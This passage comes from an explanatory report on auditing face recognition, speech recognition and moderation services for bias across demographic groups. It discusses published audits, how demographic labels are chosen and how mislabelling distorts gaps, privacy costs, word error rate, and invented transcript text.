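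*Gender Shades* compared skin types instead of races, because racial categories vary between countries and people within one category can look very different. It used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. A dermatologist assigned the final labels. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker.

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
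|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

If Buolamwini and Gebru had tested only men, they would have found that Face++ worked equally well for lighter and darker skin. If they had tested only lighter-skinned people, Microsoft's service would have looked nearly perfect. The older photo sets came close to this second mistake because most of the people in them had lighter skin.

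Most of the darker-skinned people were in African parliaments and most of the lighter-skinned people were in Nordic ones, so differences in official photography could have caused part of the gap. But South Africa's parliament has many darker-skinned and lighter-skinned members, and the same pattern appeared within its portraits.

### Naming the companies

In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the portraits through the three services again, for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. They also tested Amazon's service, which misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's, which misclassified 22.5%. Neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

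This comparison looks like strong evidence that public naming works, but it has two weaknesses. Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos only once, so nobody knows whether those services were also improving. The portraits also came from public websites, so a company could have tuned its software to them.

A third audit, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), dealt with the second problem by using new photographs. It tested Microsoft, Amazon and a newcomer, Clarifai, in October 2019. The photographs showed 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups, with ten smiling and ten unsmiling pictures of each person. The audit also tested how well the services estimated age (within eight years), named the celebrity, detected a smile and found the face. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best-served and worst-served of the four groups.

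| | Gender | Age | Name | Smile | Finding the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.3 | 29.5 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 4.3 |
| Amazon | 0.5 | 29.1 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Clarifai | 19.1 | 11.2 | 10.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Microsoft and Amazon, which the earlier audits had named, had almost no gap left in gender classification. Clarifai, which no public audit had named, had a gap of 19 points. This fits the idea that companies fix problems when a public audit embarrasses them. Because the photographs were new, it is unlikely that the two companies had just fitted their systems to the old portraits.

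Microsoft's and Amazon's services were both about 29 percentage points less accurate at guessing age for darker-skinned women than for the group each served best. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may give companies a reason to fix only the audited task. This is plausible, but nobody had measured the age gaps before the companies were named, so the naming may have had no effect on them or may even have reduced them. The celebrities' ages also differed between groups, averaging 37 for darker-skinned women and 32 for lighter-skinned women, and some ages may be harder to guess. Clarifai had the smallest age gap despite never having been named, but it got only 55% of ages right overall, which left less room for a gap between groups.

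The usual ranking of groups did not hold for every task either. All three services were worst at judging whether lighter-skinned men were smiling. An auditor who assumed that darker-skinned women always fare worst, and compared only them with everyone else, would have missed this.

Public naming probably prompts companies to quickly repair the error that the auditor measured, but these audits do not show that the repair extends to other tasks or groups. Naming can also make the next audit harder. IBM removed face recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall after *Actionable Auditing*. Withdrawing a flawed product protects some people, but Raji and colleagues point out that business customers may keep using a service that outsiders can no longer afford to test.

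### Combined groups

A service can pass a comparison by race and another by sex and still fail Black women. The error rates in this invented example, with four equally sized groups, show how.

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| White | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Both races | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The errors cancel out in every total. Computer scientists call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to suit one party.

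Differences between subgroups rarely cancel exactly. More often, averaging a small group with a larger one hides the small group's high error rate. Suppose a test has 450 White men, 450 White women, 50 Black men and 50 Black women, and the service is wrong for 14% of the Black women and 4% of everyone else. The error rate is 5% for women and 4% for men, and 9% for Black people and 4% for White people. An auditor who tolerates gaps of up to five points would pass the service on both sex and race, although the error rate for Black women is more than three times that of any other group.

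The remedy is to report results for every combination of attributes, but each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, combined race and age with lighting, image quality and facial accessories such as glasses. They trained two standard image models to classify gender and tested them on three public photo sets. Accuracy for the worst combination was up to 26 points below the overall figure, and none of the fixes they tried consistently removed such gaps. These were research models, not commercial services, but poor lighting and blur are normal in the pictures that police and shops collect, and a test on clear portraits cannot show whom they affect most. Finer groups also contain fewer people, so Aslam and colleagues ignored any combination below a minimum size.

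Even a full set of combinations misses some of what people experience. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term "intersectionality" to describe how overlapping disadvantages produce distinct experiences. Raji and colleagues admit that sorting people into four groups and comparing averages captures little of this.

### False matches in a database search

Face matching poses a different problem from gender classification. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the software finds the face, converts its features into a numerical template, and scores how similar that template is to each stored one. If the person is not in the database, any score above the threshold is a false match, and every extra picture in the database adds another chance of one.

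Suppose face recognition software wrongly matches two different people once in ten million comparisons, an error rate that sounds negligible for unlocking a phone. If the comparisons were independent, a search of 180,000 pictures would have a 1.8% chance of producing at least one false match. A search of 19 million pictures, about the size of the British police database, would have an 85% chance.

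The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the largest tests of how false matches vary between groups. Its 2019 report covered 189 algorithms and about 18 million photographs. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data cause at least part of the gap. In American police photographs, false positive rates were highest for American Indians, a group that most audits don't include.

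Large gaps remain even in the best software, according to more recent figures. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from the face-comparison software company CaraComp, cites the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* for a comparison like those NIST publishes. In March 2025, the best system's false positive rate was 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

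That ratio needs some care because it compares two extremes, which will be further apart the more finely an auditor divides people by region, sex and age. It also doesn't give the rates themselves. If the men's rate were one in ten million, the women's would be about one in 28,000. That rate hardly matters when comparing two photographs, but it matters a great deal when searching millions.

### The British police database

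The 9.9% false positive rate for Black women repeated in news reports appears in NPL's report on the police software. It comes from searches for 60 Black women at a threshold of 0.8, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. A threshold of 0.9 produced no false positives, and the table shows how the rates rise as the threshold drops below that.

| Threshold | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
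|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rate also varied by age. At 0.8, it was 0.1% for people aged 42 and over and between 2.2% and 5.2% for the younger age bands.

A different choice of searches would have hidden these differences between groups. NPL also ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. With no threshold, the right person came top in 3,510 of them, so the groups could hardly differ. With the threshold at 0.9, the software missed Black men most often (17%, compared with 10% of Black women), so the group with the most misses was not the group with the most false positives.

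The test conditions differ from police work in ways that could change these gaps. The photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many stills from security cameras. NPL built a balanced database, with about 30,000 pictures for each combination of sex and the three ethnic groups. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person searched for, so the number of pictures from that group affects the false positive rate. In the arrest figures NPL cites, Black women account for 1% of arrests across the six groups and White men for 69%. If the 19 million custody pictures have a similar mix, they include about 190,000 of Black women, six times as many as in the test, and 13 million of White men, more than 400 times as many. The real false positive rates at a given threshold could be higher for everyone, and the gap between groups could be quite different.

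NPL also estimated who in the database would appear as the top wrong candidate, at a threshold of 0.7, if police searched for the same mix of people as they arrest. White men made up 29% of these candidates and Black women 9%. NPL concludes that the mix of faces searched for can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias, which is true of the totals. But Black women's share of the wrong candidates was still nine times their share of arrests, while White men's was less than half of theirs.

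In a November 2026 report, the police inspectorate for England and Wales examined how officers use the software's suggestions. According to CaraComp, forces ran 291,341 searches of this kind in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That percentage doesn't measure how many of the matches were correct. Some officers treated a possible match as more than a lead. The inspectors found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that police did not always record their use of the system. Police forces have legal duties on equality, but a force without records can't count how often it wrongly suspects people from each group.

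*Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* (Wilding and Booth) reports that police handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, at his home and held him for almost ten hours over a burglary in a city he had never visited. The software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to face recognition by March 2026, and it attributes such errors as much to people as to machines. One case proves that the harm is real, but measuring how unequally it falls requires counting searches and outcomes by group.

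The Home Office says it has bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news story reposted by the AI Incident Database. This is probably the algorithm made by the company Idemia, which another Home Office *Summary* describes as intended for a new national face-matching service. "No statistically significant" bias is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a test on few enough people would find no significant bias in almost any algorithm.

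### Where the labels come from

NPL asked its volunteers to define their own ethnicity. Self-reporting respects people's own account of their identity, and no one is a better authority on it. But the software works from images, and people who share a label can have very different faces. NPL's Asian group, for example, includes people of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi background. People can also decline to answer, and they may differ from the people who respond.

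Annotators label what they see, as the dermatologist did for *Gender Shades*. This suits audits of face analysis and of discrimination by other people, who act on appearance. Airbnb uses human labellers for that reason, to judge the race that a user's name and photograph suggest. But lighting changes how dark skin looks, and auditors divide lighter from darker skin in different places. *Saving Face* started from ethnicity tags on celebrity fan sites and then checked skin by eye, counting types 3 to 6 as darker and 1 to 3 as lighter. Someone of type 3 could fall in either group, whereas *Gender Shades* always counted them as lighter, so "darker-skinned women" are not quite the same group in the two audits.

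A third method is to use official records. NIST used country of birth as a stand-in for race, which works badly for countries with diverse populations. Auditors of online advertising have used US voter lists that record race, but only a few states publish such lists.

Auditors who have no demographic labels often infer them. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates a person's race from their surname and where they live. LinkedIn infers gender from first names and age from graduation dates. These methods make predictable errors because surnames can change on marriage, many first names are used by both sexes, and some people graduate in middle age.

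Inferring labels from photographs is especially risky in an audit of face analysis. If an auditor had used IBM's 2017 service to sort people by sex, the service would have labelled a third of the darker-skinned women as men, removing many of the people it failed on from the group with the most errors.

Sometimes the label applies to a place instead of a person. When US regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, they noted more false positives in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That is good evidence of unequal harm between neighbourhoods, but it doesn't show which customers the system wrongly flagged.

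### What wrong labels do to a gap

Random labelling errors make a gap look smaller. Suppose a service wrongly flags 14% of group A and 4% of group B, a true gap of ten points. If 20% of the people labelled A really belong to B, and 20% of those labelled B really belong to A, the service will appear to wrongly flag 12% of A and 6% of B, a gap of six points.

If *p* is the share of people labelled A who really are in A, and *q* is the corresponding share for B, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (*p* + *q* − 1). If the labels are no better than a coin toss, the measured gap is zero.

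Labelling errors affect small groups most, even when the method seems accurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are in group A, the rest are in group B, and the method labels 90% of each group correctly. It labels 90 members of A as A, but also 90 members of B. Only half of the people labelled A are then in group A, and a real ten-point gap between the groups is measured as about five points.

*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) found the same problem in audits of advertising platforms. In these audits, the researcher runs two adverts at the same time, aimed at the same audience, and compares who sees each. The platform reports only totals, so the researcher can't correct the labels person by person. In simulations, audits that ignored labelling errors missed real bias when the bias or the sample was small. Correcting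 for the expected error rate made the bias detectable again.

An auditor can apply the same idea to the simple case above by dividing the measured gap by (*p* + *q* − 1). Estimating *p* and *q* requires a sample with trustworthy labels, drawn from people like those in the audit. The division also magnifies any chance error in the measured gap.

The formula assumes that, within each group, the service treats people with wrong labels the same as everyone else, which is often false. A method based on surnames and neighbourhoods will tend to mislabel Black people who live in mostly White areas, and a service may treat them differently from other Black people. The measured gap can then be too large or too small. Imana and colleagues cite earlier research on Uber users in which inferred race led to errors in both directions, although it could still help show which group was worse off. An auditor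 with only inferred labels can therefore be more confident in the direction of a gap than in its size, and should not treat a finding of "no gap" as reassurance.

### People whom audits leave out

NPL chose its three ethnic groups because they are the largest in the population and in arrest records. That is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it always excludes small groups. NPL reports no separate results for the 24 of its 401 volunteers who were of mixed or other ethnicity. *Saving Face* includes no young children, because of legal restrictions on showing them online. It uses only two gender labels because the services can return only two. Raji and colleagues mention transgender Uber drivers whom a face check locked out of their accounts, a failure that a test with only "male" and "female" labels would not reveal.

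Disabled people are often missing from audits for several reasons. Disability is sensitive information that few datasets record. It also covers many conditions, so a single "disabled" group would mix people whom a service affects in quite different ways. The rules for test material can also exclude people unintentionally. NPL's photographers retook pictures in which the eyes were closed, which is reasonable quality control but could exclude someone who can't hold their eyes open. A speech recognition test that leaves out people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, can't measure how well a service works for them.

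There is a similar gap in language coverage. Most of the moderation tests described earlier use English sentences, partly because English has the most labelled text. A newspaper with many Urdu-speaking readers can learn very little from an English benchmark about how a service moderates their Urdu comments. Translating the test is not enough, since insults and reclaimed slurs rarely carry over, so an auditor needs native speakers to write and label new cases.

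An audit's report should list the groups that it did not test. Otherwise readers may take silence about a group as a pass.

### The privacy cost

Testing a service on a neglected group means collecting more data about that group, often from people with good reason to fear surveillance. IBM built a diverse dataset of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them. Raji and colleagues also describe a startup that made a deal with Zimbabwe's government to collect images of the faces of millions of citizens, and being better represented in a dataset did little to make up for that.

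Even a balanced test set puts more of the burden on minorities. Raji and colleagues took equal numbers of pictures of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned celebrities from a collection that was 82% White and 7% Black. They say this made a picture from the Black group twice as likely to end up in the test. But their counts imply it was about eleven times as likely, because they took 800 of roughly 30,000 pictures from the Black group and 800 of roughly 339,000 from the White group.

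Auditors can limit the privacy risk by using public figures, as *Gender Shades* and *Saving Face* did. Their pictures are already public, so the added exposure is small. But Raji and colleagues concede that the celebrities never agreed to appear in a face-recognition test. Letting them opt out would do little good because most will never know they are in the test, and removing people later would make results from different years harder to compare.

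NPL tested police face recognition on 401 volunteers who gave informed consent, which is a better approach than scraping faces. The Metropolitan Police keeps a table linking names to test identifiers so that the volunteers can exercise their data rights. Even with so few people, the test exposed a serious gap in a system that police search hundreds of thousands of times a year. Finding that gap seems well worth holding the volunteers' data, and the result suggests that auditors of face matching rarely need to scrape millions of faces to find the worst failures.

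But a search test also needs a database. The other 180,000 or so pictures were custody photographs of about 116,000 people, and NPL mentions no consent from them. The inspectors found in 2026 that forces were keeping custody pictures they should have deleted, so auditors who borrow such pictures should first check that the police are still entitled to hold them.

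## Deciding what counts as an error

After choosing the recordings and the groups, an auditor needs a correct answer to compare each output with, called the reference, and a rule for counting the differences. Both choices can change the result. Speech recognition is a good example because a transcript can be wrong in several ways at once and people disagree about what a correct one looks like.

### Word error rate

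The standard measure for speech recognition is word error rate. A program lines up the service's transcript with the reference, usually one that a person typed, using as few changes as possible. It counts the wrong words (substitutions, *S*), missing words (deletions, *D*) and extra words (insertions, *I*), then divides by the number of words in the reference (*N*):

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

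Suppose a patient says "please send the blue form to my doctor" and the service writes "please send a blue form my doctor today". The patient said eight words. The service replaced "the" with "a", left out "to" and added "today", so the word error rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The rate can exceed 100% because a service can add any number of words.

All three errors count equally here, although the patient would probably mind the invented deadline most.

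### Race and regional speech

In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues published an audit of speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, using interviews from five American cities. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that, in the same research, the services got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of Black speakers' samples and fewer than 2% of white speakers'.

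The services were almost twice as bad for Black speakers by the first measure and more than ten times as bad by the second. Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to what a customer would notice, because a transcript with half the words wrong is practically useless. An average combines these failures with transcripts that need only minor corrections.

These figures are out of date because providers have replaced their models, but there is later evidence of similar gaps. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) examined conversations between patients and nurses in home care. An Amazon service had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to a 2026 review, *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*.

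Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, compared four ethnic groups in Washington State, including ChicanX (Mexican American) speakers and members of the Yakama, a Native American people. The table shows word error rates.

| | Apple | Amazon | Google | IBM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 24% | 9% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
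| Caucasian American | 14% | 7% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| ChicanX | 24% | 13% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Yakama | 24% | 12% | 23% | 23% | 21% |

An audit that compared only Black and white speakers would have found no gap in IBM's service and missed the 35% error rate for ChicanX speakers. The results date from 2022, although the paper was published later, and come from only four speakers per group. But the four averages fall in the same order as in an earlier study of the same region, which *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) summarises.

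The speakers read single words inside a fixed sentence, so differences in vocabulary or grammar can't explain the gaps. Scott and colleagues conclude that the services mishandle regional and ethnic pronunciation. To test this, they looked up the dictionary pronunciation of each word in a transcript and compared it with the sounds the speaker made. If a service writes "into da" for "in today", both words are wrong but most of the sounds are right. Error rates fell by 42% to 54% when they counted sounds instead of words.

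That drop is weak evidence, because almost any near miss looks better when scored sound by sound, as the researchers acknowledge. They also count how often errors coincided with three features of pronunciation, such as keeping "cot" and "caught" distinct. The three together account for fewer than 1% of the errors in every group and on every service. The 2020 audit has better evidence for the same conclusion, since the racial gap it found was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases.

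### Speakers with aphasia

In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested speech recognition services from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Rev AI on people with aphasia. Aphasia often makes writing and typing difficult too, so people with it may depend on speech recognition more than others do. The 6,185 recordings came from interviews in which people retold stories or described pictures. Of these recordings, 4,342 were of people with aphasia and 1,843 were of a control group without it.

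The researchers began with a standard audit. Every service had a higher word error rate for speakers with aphasia than for the control group, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Rev AI did best, with 12% for speakers with aphasia and 6% for the control group, and Microsoft did worst, with 17% and 9%. The researchers collected the transcripts in October 2023, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a service now.

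Even this simple comparison involved several choices. Services sometimes returned no transcript, more often for speakers with aphasia, and the researchers counted each missing transcript as a 100% error rate. Leaving these out would have made the services look more accurate than they were. The researchers also pooled all the words in each group, which gives long recordings more weight. When every recording counts equally, as in their appendix, the gaps grow to between 9 and 13 points.

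They then repeated the comparison on 1,224 recordings from each group, matched for age, gender, race, education, background noise and the number of words spoken. They describe the results as consistent. All six services still do worse for speakers with aphasia, but the appendix shows a much smaller gap of 1 to 5 points when the words are pooled.

Matching on word count may explain part of the drop. In the full set, speakers with aphasia said 27 words per recording on average and control speakers said 100. Speaking briefly is often a symptom of aphasia, so recordings that match the control group's in length will tend to come from people with milder aphasia. The unmatched gap is therefore a better guide to how the services perform for people with aphasia as a whole.

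Mei and colleagues think standard audits have three faults: they clean transcripts in only one way, compare groups that are too broad, and rely on a single measure.

### Cleaning the transcripts

Auditors clean both texts before comparing them, so that "Gonna" and "going to" don't count as different. They almost always remove capital letters and punctuation. They may also remove fillers such as "um", word fragments, and repeated words and phrases. One speaker in the study made several false starts, and full cleaning turned the sentence into "He wanted to, they were having a ball".

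Each cell below gives the average word error rate, in per cent, for speakers with aphasia and then for the control group. Every recording has equal weight in the average.

| | Fillers kept | Fillers removed | Fully cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 58 / 32 | 25 / 13 | 24 / 12 |
| AssemblyAI | 61 / 36 | 30 / 14 | 24 / 13 |
| Google | 32 / 18 | 23 / 11 | 21 / 11 |
| Microsoft | 64 / 37 | 28 / 15 | 26 / 15 |
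| OpenAI | 57 / 32 | 26 / 12 | 23 / 10 |
| Rev AI | 78 / 42 | 20 / 10 | 19 / 10 |

Rev AI is the worst of the six services for speakers with aphasia when fillers are kept and the best when they are removed. Removing them also shrinks its group gap from 36 points to 10. A provider that publishes its own comparison could pick whichever version favors it.

Most of the services drop fillers automatically, so when the reference includes every "um", each one counts as a missing word. This can't fully explain the high error rates, because Amazon's service kept fillers and still had an error rate of 58%. But the auditors' cleaning software also strips fillers from the services' transcripts, so it may have counted fillers that Amazon transcribed correctly as missing.

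The paper's text illustrates the reversal with a different pair, with OpenAI's service beating Amazon's after little cleaning but losing after the most. In the appendix, however, OpenAI's is ahead in both cases and significantly behind only when the auditors removed just fillers, so Rev AI is the clearer example.

The researchers surveyed seven members of a support group at Boston University to find out which version speakers want. Six answered the question about cleaning, and all six preferred the fully cleaned text because it was closest to what they had meant to say. The researchers therefore used it as the reference for their main results. Some participants also saw a use for rougher transcripts for tracking progress in speech therapy, and a doctor diagnosing aphasia may need every repetition.

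Six people from one group can't represent everyone with aphasia, but their answers are a good reason not to treat a word-for-word transcript as the only correct one. Auditors could score the same output against both a word-for-word reference and a cleaned one, which adds little work because the service only has to transcribe each recording once.

### Groups that are too broad

Speakers with aphasia vary widely in how they speak. Some speak fluently but use wrong words or sounds, and others struggle to produce words at all. Averaged over the six services, the word error rate was 13% for fluent speakers and 21% for non-fluent ones, compared with 7% for the control group. By type of aphasia, the rate ranged from 11.7% for anomic aphasia, a mild type, to 30.5% for global aphasia, the most severe.

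The best service also depended on the type of aphasia. OpenAI's Whisper came third for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia. Only 12 people in the study had global aphasia, so the exact ranking for them is uncertain. Still, an integrator building a tool for stroke patients could easily choose the wrong service from a table that combined all types of aphasia in one row.

Mei and colleagues also recommend taking pauses and background noise into account. On average, 30% of each recording by a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 18% in the control group. In their statistical model, aphasia adds 6.6 points of error when pauses, noise, age and several other things are held constant. Each extra percentage point of silence adds 0.23 points, so the longer pauses would add almost 3 more points for speakers with aphasia.

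Whether to include those 3 points depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the auditor wants to know why a service fails, it helps to separate pauses from pronunciation, because the two need different fixes. But people with aphasia often pause because of their aphasia, and it makes no difference to them which part of their speech the service can't handle, so an estimate that holds pauses constant leaves out some of the harm.

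*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) recommends analyzing results as finely as possible, using every available variable, so that auditors don't mistake a quirk of a dataset for bias. That is good advice for finding causes, but auditors should also publish the unadjusted gap between the groups.

### Errors that word error rate hides

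Mei and colleagues give the phrase "the metrics" as an example. A service that transcribes it as "metrics" and one that transcribes it as "the mets" both have a word error rate of 50%, but only the first keeps the meaning.

Other measures try to account for this by comparing the meaning of the two texts or by counting wrong characters instead of wrong words. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) found that two measures, EmbER and SemDist, exposed biases and disagreements between models that word error rate missed. In the aphasia study, the services did worse for speakers with aphasia on the alternative measures as well as on word error rate. Using several measures won't always change the conclusion, but consistent results make it more convincing.

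None of these measures is designed to detect sentences that nobody said. If a service adds ten invented words to an otherwise perfect transcript of 1,000 words, the word error rate is 1%, even if those words include a diagnosis or a threat. Most people would call that rate excellent.

### Invented text

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, looked for such inventions in Whisper's output. They ran 13,140 recordings of people with and without aphasia, each about a sentence long, through the service twice in April and May 2023. Invented text tends to change between runs, while correctly transcribed words stay the same. The researchers therefore checked by hand the recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the speaker had said.

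At least one of the two runs produced confirmed invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. Across both runs, 312 of about 26,000 transcripts contained invented text, so transcribing a recording once carried a risk of about 1.2%. The true rate was probably higher, because the method misses invented text that was the same in both runs.

Of the 312 transcripts, 38% contained something harmful, in three broad categories:

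- **Violence, sexual content or stereotypes (19%).** One speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella. Whisper added that he had killed a number of people.
- **False names, relationships or health conditions (13%).** After a man said that his wife had made him a doctor's appointment, Whisper added a question about what kind of handicap she had.
- **False authority (8%).** Whisper ended some stories by thanking people for watching, and ended another by sending readers to the website of the US disaster agency.

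The rest, such as a phrase repeated several times, were less alarming. A reader can usually tell that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", but an invented sentence is often fluent, with no sign that anything is wrong. Mei and colleagues cite press reports that a medical transcription tool built on Whisper had transcribed more than seven million doctor visits.

Whisper invented text for 1.7% of recordings by people with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings by the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that pauses are part of the reason, because Whisper then has only background noise to transcribe. Recordings by people with aphasia were 41% silence, compared with 15% for the control group, and within each group the recordings with invented text had slightly more silence than the others.

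In the statistical model, increasing silence from 15% to 41% of a recording raises the odds of invented text by about 28%, with other features held constant. The observed rate of invented text was about 40% higher for people with aphasia. Pauses could therefore explain a good part of the difference, though the estimate is uncertain and recordings with more words were also more likely to produce invented text.

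When the researchers ran the 187 recordings again in December 2023, Whisper invented text for only 12, but nine of those were by people with aphasia. Five other services invented nothing on the same recordings. On its own this is weak evidence in their favour, since the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper failed, and other services might fail on different ones. Mei and colleagues' later audit is more informative because it used a new selection of recordings. It again found invented text only from Whisper, and 53 of the 56 confirmed cases came from people with aphasia.

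Some versions of Whisper still invent text. In autumn 2026, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Whisper-1 service ten clips without speech. It returned text for all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." OpenAI's streaming version of Whisper correctly returned no text. Any audit of speech recognition should include a few silent recordings, since they are free to make and every word in the output is an error.

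### Similar scores, different failures

Mansoor and colleagues' paper, also called *Beyond Word Error Rate*, is mainly about dictation, where the software puts the text straight into a person's message. They tested 11 systems on 106 scripted English messages. On messages read aloud in a quiet room, the word error rate was 7.4% for Zoom's Scribe and 7.3% for OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe. On whispered messages, Zoom's rate was 34.7% and OpenAI's was 8.8%.

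Zoom's service mostly failed by leaving words out. It dropped 28% of the whispered words, compared with 1% for OpenAI's. A missing sentence can be harder to notice than a garbled one, because the remaining text may still read well.

The researchers work for a company that makes dictation software, is developing its own speech model and does business with some of the providers it tested. One member of the team read all 106 messages, and only 16 of them were whispered. These are good reasons for caution, but the team has published its English recordings, transcripts and code, so others can check the scores.

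The whispering result also held in an outside collection of recordings, in which 107 people read the same passage normally and in a whisper. Whispering raised Zoom's average error rate from 0.9% to 25.0%, and OpenAI's from 1.3% to 2.1%. Zoom's rate varied widely between speakers, and 45 of the 107 had a whispered error rate of at least 20%, while none did with OpenAI's service. So an integrator whose users often whisper, because they share a room or have trouble with their voice, needs to test whispered speech with many speakers.

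### What the speaker said or meant

The dictation study also scored each English transcript against both the script that the reader was meant to follow and what the reader said. These two references differed in 85 of the 106 messages because the reader repeated, skipped or corrected words.

Google's Gemini has a standard setting that writes down every word and a Smart setting that removes repetitions and false starts. On quiet speech, Smart had an error rate of 3.9% when measured against the script, compared with 6.9% for the standard setting. When measured against what the reader said, the standard setting had the lower rate, 3.7% compared with 4.6%. That difference could be due to chance, but Smart's large advantage had disappeared. As with the cleaned transcripts of speakers with aphasia, which setting is better depends on whether the user wants a record of their speech or a finished message.

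For some languages, even the spelling of the reference is open to dispute. At their default settings, the systems had error rates of 49% to 62% on Emirati Arabic, the worst results among the languages and dialects that all of them struggled with. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so some words counted as errors may be correct but spelled differently in the reference. An auditor who compared Emirati Arabic with German could therefore overstate the difference in how well the systems serve their speakers. Some researchers score dialect transcripts against several acceptable references, which is fairer but requires people who know the dialect to write them.

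Systems from Meta and AssemblyAI wrote 17 and 18 of the 20 Urdu clips, respectively, mostly in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Spoken Urdu and Hindi are close, so many of the words may have been right, but word error rate counts them as wrong. That is fair if the transcript is for someone who reads only the Urdu script, but too harsh if the text is only used to trigger a voice command.

### Disputed labels

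Moderation has the same problem, though less visibly. A "hateful" label in a dataset usually combines several people's opinions of a comment, and the auditor or the dataset's creators have to decide what to do when those people disagree.

In an invented set of 100 comments, the annotators agree that 20 are hateful and 60 are harmless, but they disagree about the other 20. A service flags all the clearly hateful comments, none of the clearly harmless ones and half of the disputed ones.

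| The auditor treats disputed comments as | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0% | 25% |
| Harmless | 12.5% | 0% |
| Unusable, and removes them | 0% | 0% |

The service's output is the same in every row, but it looks too lenient in the first, too strict in the second and perfect in the third. Hartmann and colleagues took the third approach in their overall tests on two of their four datasets, so those results apply only to easy cases.

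The choice can also create or hide a gap between groups. If annotators disagree on 20 of every 100 comments about one group and on none of those about another, the gap in missed hate could be 25 points or zero, depending on the row.

When labellers disagree, a majority vote doesn't establish who is right. Suppose ten people label a comment, and the two who belong to the group it mentions find it hateful while the other eight don't. The majority label is "harmless", so if a service flags the comment, the audit counts a false positive. The two may have recognised an insult that the others didn't know, or they may have misread a joke. An auditor who sees only the majority label can't tell that the labellers disagreed.

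It is better to keep each annotator's vote separate. With the separate votes in Civil Comments, for example, an auditor can see how the results change when the threshold for a label drops from half of the annotators to a fifth. If the dataset also records who the annotators were, the auditor can check whether the service agrees with some groups of people more than others. More annotators can't settle a disagreement about values, so a newspaper would still have to decide whose view its rules should follow.

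Some labels in image datasets record facts, such as a celebrity's age on the day of the picture or whether two photographs show the same person, even if that is hard to establish. Others, such as whether someone is smiling, are partly judgements. The services in *Saving Face* did worst on lighter-skinned men's smiles. The services may have been at fault, but if the people who labelled the photographs judged faint smiles differently on men and women, the labels could have produced some of the gap. Having a second set of annotators label the photographs without seeing the first set's labels would show how many are in doubt.

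### When the target is unfair

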